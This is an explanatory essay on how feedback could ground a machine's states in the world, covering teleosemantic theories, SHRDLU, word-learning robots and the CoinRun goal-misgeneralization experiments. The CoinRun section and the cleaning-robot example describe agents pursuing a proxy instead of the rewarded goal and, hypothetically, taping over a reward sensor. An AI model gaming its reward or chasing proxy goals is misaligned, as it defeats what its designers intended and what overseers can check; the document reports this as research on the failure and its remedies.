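# Reinforcement Learning, Human Feedback and Interaction with an Environment as Routes to Grounding

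## What it takes for a machine's states to be about the world

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The word "Paris" stands for a city, and so does a dot on a map. Whether anything inside a computer stands for a city in the same way is an old question. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, have revived the question because they write correct sentences about Paris even though their basic training uses only text.

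According to one family of theories, feedback can make a machine's states be about the world. A machine acts, the result turns out well or badly, and training changes the machine accordingly. The feedback may be a reward in a game, a human rating, code passing a test, a robot setting a cup down in the right place, or another agent responding correctly. On this view, if a state survived training because it helped the machine deal with cups, it may be about cups, regardless of how an observer interprets it. Philosophers first developed this idea for animals, mostly from the 1980s on, and the theory that people now apply to machines comes largely from that work.

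### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about symbolic AI, in which a program combines strings of tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A person can read the strings as being about horses, but that reading plays no part in the processing. Harnad compared the tokens to the print in a book, which gets its meaning from the minds of its readers. The comparison follows John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by applying rules about the shapes of the characters.

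Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of unknown characters she looks up leads only to more unknown characters, which she must look up in turn, without end. Harnad thought this difficult rather than impossible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by relying on a first language and what they know about the world. A learner with no first language would have no way out of the circle of definitions. Harnad argued that a purely symbolic program is in this position.

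The standard reply at the time was that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is most of the problem, because picking out horses among all the shapes that reach the eye is a large part of cognition. His solution begins at the senses. An iconic representation is a copy of what falls on the sensory surface, and comparing two copies is enough to tell whether two inputs differ. A categorical representation keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever a viewer might confuse with them. A system, perhaps a neural network, has to learn to detect most of these features from experience. The symbol "horse" then names what the system picks out this way. Further symbols are defined by descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

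Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this does not yet break the circle. They distinguish five things researchers have called grounding. Sensorimotor grounding, which is Harnad's proposal, ties a word to sensory and motor representations in the same system. Relational grounding ties words to other words, communicative grounding brings speakers to a shared use of a word, and epistemic grounding ties words to entries in a store of facts. Each of these four links one representation to another and leaves open what links any of them to the world. The fifth, referential grounding, ties a representation to the thing in the world it is about, whatever an outside interpreter thinks. Here, "grounding" on its own means referential grounding.

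The criticism is a little harsh on Harnad, because his detectors do respond to horses. But responding to horses doesn't by itself make a detector's state about horses. The detector might also respond to a donkey, and the response alone doesn't determine whether that is an error.

Neural networks do not remove the difficulty either. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols because patterns of use shape them. But the model still computes them from other numbers, and the question of what makes any of them about a horse remains.

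### Information, use and selection

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, and that a system uses because it stands for that thing. Its content is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why some states must have content without anyone interpreting them. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers connect it with a certain thought. That thought needs a meaning too, and if its meaning comes from further thoughts that interpret it, the explanation never ends.

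Teleosemantics is the family of theories in which a state's content depends on what that state has the function of indicating or bringing about. The core idea is easiest to understand as three conditions, added one at a time.

Fire causes smoke, so the presence of smoke makes fire more likely. In this thin sense, smoke carries information about fire, and cells in the brain's primary visual cortex carry information about edges. A state seems to need a link of this kind to be about edges, since a state that varied independently of edges would not help in dealing with them. But the link is too common to be sufficient. Every effect carries information about its causes, and a cell that fires at edges also carries information about the light on the retina.

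Information also leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a state represents whatever causes it, then Joan's state, which is usually caused by cats but this time by a fox, represents "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Any other cause would be added to the content in the same way. But a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state presents something as so when it is not, because a state that could not be wrong does not present the world as being one way rather than another.

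Most theories also require that the system use the state to guide what it does next, and use it because of the information it carries. A thermometer that nobody reads carries information about the temperature, but no system uses that information to guide its behaviour. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Looking up makes sense when an eagle is near and wastes effort otherwise, so the response is a better guide to the eagle call's meaning than the call's causes, which may include fast clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

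The way a signal is used does not by itself make it possible for the signal to be wrong. Suppose a cloud passes, one monkey gives the eagle call and the others look up. Nothing in that sequence makes the call a mistake, since both the call and the response could just as well be to eagles-or-clouds. To count it as a mistake, one has to say what the call is for.

Under the last condition, the answer depends on history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but hearts exist today because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping, not by making a noise. The selected function of a state or part is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept it, so the heart's selected function is pumping. Something can have a selected function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why it counts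 as damaged. Looking up saved monkeys' lives when there was an eagle, but not when there was only a cloud. So the call means that there is an eagle, and a call at a cloud is false.

Papineau gives the rule in a general form. Take a system that responds to a state R with behaviour B, and whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E. Then R represents C, where C is the condition that will ensure that B brings about E. (Success semantics, a close relative, puts the satisfaction of an agent's desires where this rule has a biological purpose.)

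On this rule, what a state is about doesn't depend on how often the state is true. An alarm call can mean that an eagle is near even if most such calls are false alarms. Evolution can favour a call that is usually false because a needless glance does little harm, while a missed eagle may be fatal. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though nearly all sperm die without doing so. A good result also doesn't make a state true. If a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens on a pool halfway there, it gets its drink, but its belief about the stream was still false. So neither a high error rate nor a lucky success settles what a machine's states are about.

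Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp assembles, by pure chance, a perfect physical copy of him. Swampman talks just as Davidson did, but no part of him has a history of selection, so on the standard theories none of his states is about anything. This follows directly from the appeal to history that made error possible, but many people find it incredible. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading teleosemanticists, reply that the intuition is mistaken, just as it was natural but wrong in 1700 to think there could be water without H2O. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the parallel for networks. If an untrained network's random starting values happened to match a trained language model's values, its states would have no referential grounding, although even a short period of training afterwards would begin to supply it.

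### What the frog's detector represents

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it, and enough of these are edible insects for the frog to live on. Such things activate cells in the frog's visual system, and this activity triggers the strike. The activity carries information about what is in front of the frog, the motor system uses that information, and natural selection preserved the arrangement because it fed past frogs. Does the activity represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving?

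What counts as a mistake depends on what the frog's state means. When an experimenter flicks a pellet past and the frog snaps at it, the frog is wrong if its state means "fly" or "food", but right if it means "small, dark and moving". If the frog snaps at an edible moth, it is wrong only if its state means "fly".

Jerry Fodor pressed the problem in 1990 by supposing that, in the frog's habitat, all flies are small, dark moving things and all small, dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then the same habit as snapping at small, dark moving things, so evolution cannot have favoured one over the other. Dropping the assumption does not help much. The detector responded to small, dark moving things, which put insects in the frog's stomach and so nourished the frog. Each of these steps helps to explain why frogs still have the detector.

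Millikan argues that the frog's state represents food. She divides a representational system into a producer, which makes the state, and a consumer, which acts on it, and holds that evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. The state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains the consumer's survival. The frog's prey-catching system has the job of feeding the frog, and past strikes did this only when the tongue caught food. The same reasoning applies to the honeybee's waggle dance, which means that there is nectar at a certain distance in a certain direction, because the other bees had to find nectar there for following the dance to be useful.

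Neander argues that the frog's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. It holds that a state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and that a system responds to a thing only if the thing causes the state. Nothing in a frog's eye or brain is sensitive to nutritional value, and evolution cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Errors are rarer on this reading, but they still occur. For instance, frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

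The argument over what a frog's perceptual state represents has gone on for more than thirty years. Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World*, proposed judging theories by whether their contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, rather than by intuition. He argued that Millikan's theory fails this test because it wrongly includes being food in the content and leaves out being small, dark and moving. Manolo Martínez prefers something like "fly", because membership of a natural kind explains why the other properties occur together. Daniel Dennett thinks it harmless if the question has no exact answer. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, reports a consensus that no proposal so far is convincing. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, has since offered a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics.

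Paul Pietroski's invented animals, the kimu, show how the choice of theory changes what a state represents. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Each morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a living kimu may never have met a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them if they had a red flag. Pietroski finds this absurd, but Millikan accepts it. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

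A trained machine can easily be in the kimu's position. It may respond to a proxy that accompanied the intended target during training, so that responding to the proxy could have earned the same reward. Theories that attribute content to the machine's state may then differ on whether that content is the target or the proxy.

### Signals near at hand, and Shea's list

Whether the frog's state represents flies, food or small dark things, it represents something outside the frog. A more worrying possibility is that a state represents only a signal at the system's own surface. Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, encountered this problem with bacteria. Some ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that steer them down towards the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held over them makes them swim up to their death. This is a mistake if the magnets'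 function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but the magnets are working perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria detect the sediment only through the field, so evolution could not select for one function without the other.

Dretske appealed to learning to explain how a state can represent a distant object rather than the nearer signals that connect the animal to it. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same object, there is no fixed set of nearer signals for its state to represent, and the object is what all those ways have in common. Critics dispute whether this works. Dretske still gave learning a special role in his later writings, where he held that the contents that explain an animal's behaviour arise through learning, above all through conditioning by reward. Neander appeals to evolution instead. It favoured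 responses to the light from an object as a means of responding to the object, and never the other way round, so the state represents the object.

Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics" is the newest of the four theories and the easiest to apply to a network. Shea does without a separate producer and consumer, which are hard to find in a brain whose parts nearly all feed into one another. He begins with an outcome that a system brings about reliably, from different inputs and in different circumstances. An inner state gets its content from its correlation with something in the world, or from a match in structure, provided that this relation helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. But the outcome must also be one that counts as success. Shea lists three processes that can fix this:

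- natural selection, when the outcome helped ancestors to survive and reproduce;
- persistence, when it has helped to keep this individual organism alive;
- learning from feedback, when earlier results made the system likelier to produce the outcome again.

Deliberate design can also give a system a task, but it cannot explain where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. Persistence counts only for organisms. For most trained machines that leaves learning from feedback, which can produce functions that the other two processes would not. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new function in Shea's sense, though pressing the lever does nothing for its survival.

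Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates Shea's theory with people who learn to sort images into two kinds. Units in their brains come to correlate with particular images. Because this correlation holds during training, their answers are often right, and the reward for right answers entrenches the sorting procedure. On the theory, those units therefore represent those images.

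Rupert doubts that success belongs in the explanation. He thinks cognitive science explains distinctive patterns of behaviour, whether or not they count as successful. For example, it uses representations to explain delusions, and to explain why people who see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are then more likely to write "lamp" in a list of furniture. Success and failure hardly apply to such cases. Rupert expects much of Shea's theory to survive without the appeal to success, with content depending on whatever correlations explain stable behaviour. If he is right, feedback matters because it stabilises behaviour, and it no longer provides a standard of success. Error would then have to be explained in some other way.

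### How training changes a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and training methods differ in what determines each adjustment.

Pre-training is the first stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely in that context. Because the program checks predictions only against the text, the model scores better by predicting a falsehood where the text contains one.

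Supervised learning usually works from examples that come with answers, such as labeled photographs. Language models are commonly trained this way after pre-training, on instructions paired with good responses. Imitation learning applies the same method to the recorded actions of a demonstrator, which the system learns to reproduce. A person might steer a robot arm by hand to move a cup while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and a network then learns to produce those movements from those images. No reward depends on the result, so a recording in which the cup fell over counts as much as one in which it stayed upright, unless someone removes the failed recording before training.

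Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to supply the right answer. The system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action. The system may find actions that no person would have demonstrated. But something must still supply the reward, such as a game's scoring rule, a sensor or a test program. In preference fine-tuning, the basis of Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for grounding in chatbots, the reward comes from human ratings or from a model of them.

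Referential grounding requires training to give some state a world-involving function, one whose fulfilment depends on how things are outside the text or signals the system processes. Predicting the next token does not look like such a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that it is only a language model's proximate function, and that the model may also have ultimate functions, such as describing the world correctly, which it fulfils by predicting tokens. They think pre-training alone can establish these ultimate functions in limited domains, and they present this as the more controversial of their claims. Reinforcement learning seems better placed to establish world-involving functions, because an action can change something and the reward can depend on that change. Whether the reward does depend on the change varies from one system to another.

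### Four questions to ask of a trained machine

A cleaning robot might learn by reinforcement, receiving a reward whenever its dirt sensor reads zero. After training, some state in its network would become active when the robot faces a dirty patch and send the robot towards it. One can ask four questions to find out whether that state is about dirt.

1. What feedback shaped the states? The reward may have shaped only some of them. If engineers took the robot's vision network ready-made from a program that learned from labelled photographs, the state in question may owe more to the labels than to any cleaning.
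2. What did that feedback depend on? In this case it depended on a sensor reading. So long as the sensor read zero only over clean floor, the reward depended on the floor as well. If a piece of tape over the sensor would have earned just as much, and the robot had the chance to put one there, the link to the floor is weaker.
3. What explains the system's success? The state may have helped because it tracked dirt. Or the dirt in the training rooms may always have lain near the windows, so that tracking brightness was enough. Researchers can tell these apart by moving the dirt, or by changing the state inside the network and watching where the robot goes.
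4. When would a state count as wrong? If the state is about dirt, it misrepresents when a dark but clean tile sets it off. If it is about dark patches, the same response is correct. And if no condition of the floor could make the state wrong, it is not about the floor at all.

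## SHRDLU: instructions carried out in a simulated world of blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. A screen showed a simulated table with blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm, which the program drew from its own records of where everything was. A person could tell the arm to pick something up, ask what was in the box, or ask why the arm had moved a pyramid.

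SHRDLU could act, and its actions could fail. But it did not learn from feedback, because Winograd wrote the links between its words and its blocks by hand.

### Word meanings as procedures

*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) explains that the program's records were a list of short facts, for example that object B1 was a block, that it was red, that it stood at certain coordinates and that it supported object B2.

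Other parts of the program were procedures for changing these facts. To clear the top of an object, the program checked whether the object supported anything. If so, the program got rid of that thing and checked again. To get rid of a thing, it called another procedure, which looked for an empty place on the table and called further procedures to move the hand there. Winograd wrote these procedures in PLANNER, a programming language in which each step is a goal. The program sets up smaller goals to reach it and goes back to try another option when one fails.

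SHRDLU also represented the meanings of words as procedures. It translated the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short program that looked for a block, checked that it was red and had equal sides, looked for a pyramid, and checked that the block supported it. If a check failed, the program tried another object. SHRDLU could use the same program to choose an object to move, answer a question, or test whether a particular object fitted the description.

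Even the word "the" had a procedure, which looked for the one object the speaker could have in mind. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" in a scene with three pyramids, the program replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. Three lines later it accepted "the pyramid" because its previous answer had mentioned one.

The parser consulted the program's other parts while it worked out the grammar of each sentence, so it could use the state of the simulated table to choose between readings. Ben-Avi's *Shrdlu* gives the example "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", which could mean putting a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or putting the pyramid on a block that is already in the box. The parser first grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" together. When it checked the records and found no blue pyramid on a block, it went back and took the second reading.

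### One command, from sentence to explanation

In the published dialogue, the user asks whether the program will stack up both red blocks and either a pyramid or a green cube. This is grammatically a question, but the program treats it as a command because it concerns something the arm can do.

The records listed two red blocks, a large one and a small cube. They also listed more than one green cube, and the program chose one with nothing on top of it. The arm put this green cube on the large red block. The small red cube was to go on top, but a green pyramid was standing on it. At that point the program was working on a chain of goals:

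1. Stack up the three blocks, as the user had asked.
2. To do that, put the red cube on the green cube.
3. To do that, clear the top of the red cube.
4. To do that, get rid of the pyramid.
5. To do that, pick the pyramid up.

A chain like this ended in an instruction to move the hand to particular coordinates. The program updated the picture and its record of what supported the pyramid to match. When the arm had finished the stack, the program printed "OK".

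Later the user asked why the program had picked up the pyramid, and it answered that this was to get rid of the pyramid. When the user typed "why did you do that?", the program said it was to clean off the red cube. Asked again, it said this was to put the cube on a large green cube, then that this was to stack up the three blocks, and finally "because you asked me to". The program had kept parts of the chain of goals, and each "why" question moved it one step up the chain. A "how" question moved it down to the smaller goals through which it had reached a larger one. The explanations were accurate because they cited the goals that had produced the movement.

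### Whether "block" was about anything

Jerry Fodor argued in a 1980 paper, which appears in Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*, that if SHRDLU has beliefs about blocks, "all its beliefs are false", because the blocks do not exist. He compared the program to a computer dreaming that it is a robot. His larger point was that this makes no difference to how the program runs, because it works on the form of its records and would do so in the same way if they described real blocks.

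A simulated block consisted only of the program's data about it. This is a problem for the possible reply that the records were about the simulated blocks and nearly always true of them. If the records listed B1 as supporting B2, no further fact about B1 could make them wrong. If a fault had made the screen show B2 on the table, the picture would have been mistaken, because it was meant to follow the records.

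A sentence could still be false relative to the program's records. When the user said that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program answered that there had been only four, and listed them. But nothing outside the records could make them true or false, whereas a frog's internal state can be right or wrong about whether there is a fly.

The program's history does not help either. Asked to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and answered "I can't". The failure changed nothing about how it would handle "stack" or "pyramid" the next time. Nor had earlier successes played any part in fixing what those words did. So on theories that derive content from selection or learning, "block" was not about blocks. (Some philosophers hold that a designer's purposes can supply functions instead, but Winograd did not write the program to control a real robot.)

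SHRDLU could learn new words from definitions. The user told it that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and it built one. Like the defined symbols in Harnad's proposal, "steeple" could inherit only whatever connection "cube" and "pyramid" already had to the world.

### The critics, and Winograd's second thoughts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1998) recalled in a lecture at the University of Houston that some researchers had hoped to get from blocks to everyday life by programming larger and larger worlds. He had long argued that this would not work. The word "own" illustrates his objection. In the dialogue, the user says that the blue pyramid is his, and the program later reports correctly that he owns it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that the program only checked whether a thing was labeled "owned". Dreyfus argued in *What Computers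 Still Can't Do* that a better test of ownership would not be enough, because people understand owning through buying, lending, stealing, giving and many other activities that are part of all areas of human life. In his view, there is no small, self-contained world of owning that one could program first and join to others later.

John Haugeland made a similar complaint in 1985 by imagining that someone offers SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in the program's vocabulary, and each definition the user supplies contains another word that is missing from it. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) describes making the same offer to Claude, Anthropic's language model, after asking it to pretend it had a world of blocks. Claude answered that it had no way to take a squirt gun but could add a red block if the user wanted one.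 It also declined to put a large block on a pyramid, because the block would fall off.

The author concludes that the model has the broad knowledge Haugeland found missing, "or at least of how we talk about such things". That qualification matters for grounding. SHRDLU's "OK" at least corresponded to a change in a separate set of records. When Claude reported that it had placed a red block on the table, no block existed outside the conversation, not even a simulated one. SHRDLU did lack broad knowledge, but supplying that knowledge does not connect words to things.

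Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, named SHRDLU as one of the programs his Chinese room argument applied to. He also argued that putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs would not give it understanding. He imagined himself inside the robot, as in the Chinese room. Some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would drive the motors, but he would not know this and would still understand nothing. He concluded that the robot would have no mental states about anything.

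This argument is less convincing against theories that rely on history and use. They don't require whatever carries out the rules to know what the symbols are about, just as a single cell in a frog's eye doesn't have to know about flies. But Searle is right that adding a camera is not enough, because it makes the symbols depend on what is in front of the robot, which meets only the first of the conditions for content.

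Winograd came to think the approach had a basic limit. With Fernando Flores he wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which the course notes *Creativity and Commitment* quote at length. They argued that a program can work only with the objects, properties and relations its programmer has spelled out, and they called the result "blindness". One of their examples is DOCTOR, an early program that imitated a therapist. If a user told it "I am swallowing poison", it would ask how long the user had been swallowing poison. Winograd and Flores thought SHRDLU had the same limit, even though it could reason and DOCTOR could not. They also held that understanding language involves making commitments and being responsible for them, which they thought a computer could never do.

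They did not expect learning to help, because in the learning programs they had in mind, training adjusted some weights inside a structure that the programmer had already fixed. This objection is much weaker now that networks form many of their own categories during training. Their point about commitment doesn't depend on how a program gets its categories, so better learning does not weaken it.

### Machines that learned words from sensors

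Deb Roy, also at MIT, set out to replace the hand-written links with learned ones. Roy and Alex Pentland described a model called CELL in *Learning Words from Sights and Sounds* (2002). They recorded six caregivers talking to infants under a year old while playing with seven kinds of toys: balls, shoes, keys, cars, trucks, dogs and horses. They paired each utterance with camera images of the toy in play. Nobody marked where one word ended and the next began, or which word was the toy's name.

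CELL first turned the speech into a series of likely speech sounds, using a network trained beforehand on other recordings, and turned each image into a description of the object's shape. It then looked for stretches of sound that came up again within a few utterances while a similar shape was in view. Each such pairing of a sound with a shape was a candidate word. Finally, CELL tested the candidates against the longer record and kept those with high mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another:

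I(A;V) = Σ P(a,v) log [P(a,v) / (P(a)P(v))]

Here A is whether an utterance contains the sound, V is whether the images show the shape, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. If the sound is equally common with every toy, as "the" roughly is, A and V are independent and the result is close to zero. The sound "ball" scores higher because caregivers say it mostly when there is a ball.

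Only a little over a quarter of CELL's best candidates began and ended exactly where a word did. But about seven in ten corresponded to a single word, allowing for small errors at the edges, and more than half were also paired with the right kind of toy. A version that searched for repeated sounds without using the images did much worse on all three measures. So the images helped CELL find words as well as connect them with things.

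Later work has used far more natural data. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 60 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera worn by one young child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

*Mental Imagery for a Conversational Robot* (2004), by Roy, Kai-yuh Hsiao and Nikolaos Mavridis, describes Ripley, a robot arm with cameras and a gripper that moved real objects on a table in response to spoken requests. Like SHRDLU, Ripley kept a model of the table and the objects on it. But it updated this model from its cameras, so the model could be wrong about where an object was, and looking again could correct it. The model also kept track of objects that were out of view, and Ripley could work out how the table looked from where the speaker stood, which it needed to tell "my left"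 from "your left".

### What learning adds to a hand-written link

In SHRDLU, "block" was linked to certain records because Winograd had programmed the link. CELL paired "ball" with round shapes because caregivers had said the word when balls were in front of them. If they had called the balls "shoes", CELL would have paired "shoe" with round shapes instead. The learned link therefore depends on how people use the word and on what the objects look like, and it can extend to a new ball.

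But CELL learned only a correlation between sounds and images. It selected among its candidates by how well a sound and an image agreed, so photographs of balls would have worked as well as real balls. If it applied "ball" to an orange, nothing in its training made that a mistake, because CELL never used its words in a task that could fail if the object was an orange.

Ripley handled real objects, and its gripper could miss them. A miss could lead Ripley to correct its record of where the object was, but it did not change what the object's name meant to the robot, because Ripley's designers had written most of its word meanings by hand. CELL learned words but did not act on them. A robot's success with balls can help determine what "ball" means to it only if the results of its actions change the link between the word and the thing.

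## CoinRun: what an agent represents when it is rewarded for reaching a coin

In reinforcement learning, unlike in CELL or Ripley, the results of actions change the network that produces those actions. This can still leave much undetermined about what the network learns. One program learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and played it well, with touching a coin as its only source of reward. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it.

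### The coin, the wall and the way right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether a program that has learned some levels of a game can play new ones. The character starts at the far left of each level and dies if it hits an obstacle or a monster. Touching the coin at the far right gives the game's only reward and ends the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun from screen pixels, using 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents became good at getting there. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

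Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Next they trained agents on sets of levels, some of which had randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more.

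The original agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, but the two connected networks used in training learned different things. The "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave the highest value to being at the end wall. The "actor", which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates, learned to go right. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, where they were highest, but the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

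The same team found other proxies in other games. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected far more than they needed. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had.

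### Later work on the same failure

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment but made the moved coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the visible coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents had done slightly better than accident would explain, so the coin may have had some small influence on them. Shah's team also found that agents trained with the coin at random places in only the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere.

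*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent with a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and the crude program in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference came from the trained agent avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

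They then used a proprietary algorithm that let an agent look at some of the new levels without receiving any reward there. From the old rewards and these new levels, the algorithm produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person had to identify the correct one, which they could do by choosing between two pictures. After that one choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both hypotheses at once.

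A few varied levels do not always solve the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In two of the games, standard training kept producing the wrong behaviour until the goal and the proxy differed in about 10% of the levels, while 1% was enough in the third.

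Training levels that place the cheese away from the corner may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that these levels make up a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner does perfectly on all the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops at a policy that is close to the best, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that always runs to the corner.

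Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the program soon gives it many such levels. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this method rules out goal misgeneralization. Real versions usually did better than standard training, though one did worse in the game with keys and chests. The strongest version, which was told the best possible score for every level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goal from the proxy. But the method needs levels that distinguish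 the goal from the proxy and a reward that is correct in those levels, and someone who has not thought of the proxy may supply neither.

### Success semantics

These experiments show what the agents did, but we need a theory of content to say whether an agent that runs past the coin is mistaken about the coin. Success semantics is a natural choice because it explains content through successful action.

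The idea comes from Frank Ramsey's 1927 paper "Facts and Propositions". His example is a chicken that avoids eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey observed that avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. One can therefore say that the chicken believes they are poisonous, and that its belief is true if they are.

In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned this into a theory of all beliefs. A belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire. Suppose Mary wants to eat her dinner only if it isn't poisoned, and a state of her brain makes her push the plate away. Pushing it away gives her what she wants if the food is poisoned, so the state is a belief that the food is poisoned.

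One of the two objections Nanay (2012) discusses in *Success semantics* is that success usually depends on several beliefs at once. If I go to the kitchen cupboard for cookies, I need to be right about where both the cupboard and the cookies are. Defenders answer that each belief also contributes to many other actions, so we can work out its content from all of them together, as we would solve simultaneous equations.

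The other objection is harder to answer. All my beliefs about the cookies may be true, and I may still fail to get them because someone has locked the cupboard. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that people often act when they think they merely have a chance of success, so they need no such belief. And if one defines the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory becomes true by definition. Nanay suggests returning to Ramsey's original claim, which covered only simple beliefs that are not expressed in words. The restricted theory covers the states that directly guide an action, such as a reach or a jump. That suits CoinRun, where such states are the only plausible candidates for representations.

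### What a desire is for

Whyte explains the content of beliefs by what would fulfil desires. The obvious way to explain the content of desires relies on beliefs in turn, because it treats a desire as being for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. We can define two things together if we say enough about how they connect with everything else. But with these two definitions, we have said only that some pairs of states cause actions that fulfil one of the pair if the other is true, and we haven't explained "fulfil" or "true".

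Whyte's solution was to find some desires whose content does not depend on beliefs. He proposed that such a basic desire is for whatever would both end the desire and make the agent more likely to repeat what it had just done the next time it has that desire. Eating cherries ends a desire to eat cherries and strengthens the habit that led to eating them. A hard blow to the stomach might also end the desire, but it would not make anyone more likely to repeat what led to the blow.

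Whyte himself saw two problems. Suppose Prema wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. Her desire is fulfilled, but it does not go away and she learns nothing. Or suppose she wants to eat real cherries but eats imitation ones that taste the same. Her desire goes away and her behaviour is reinforced, although she did not get what she wanted.

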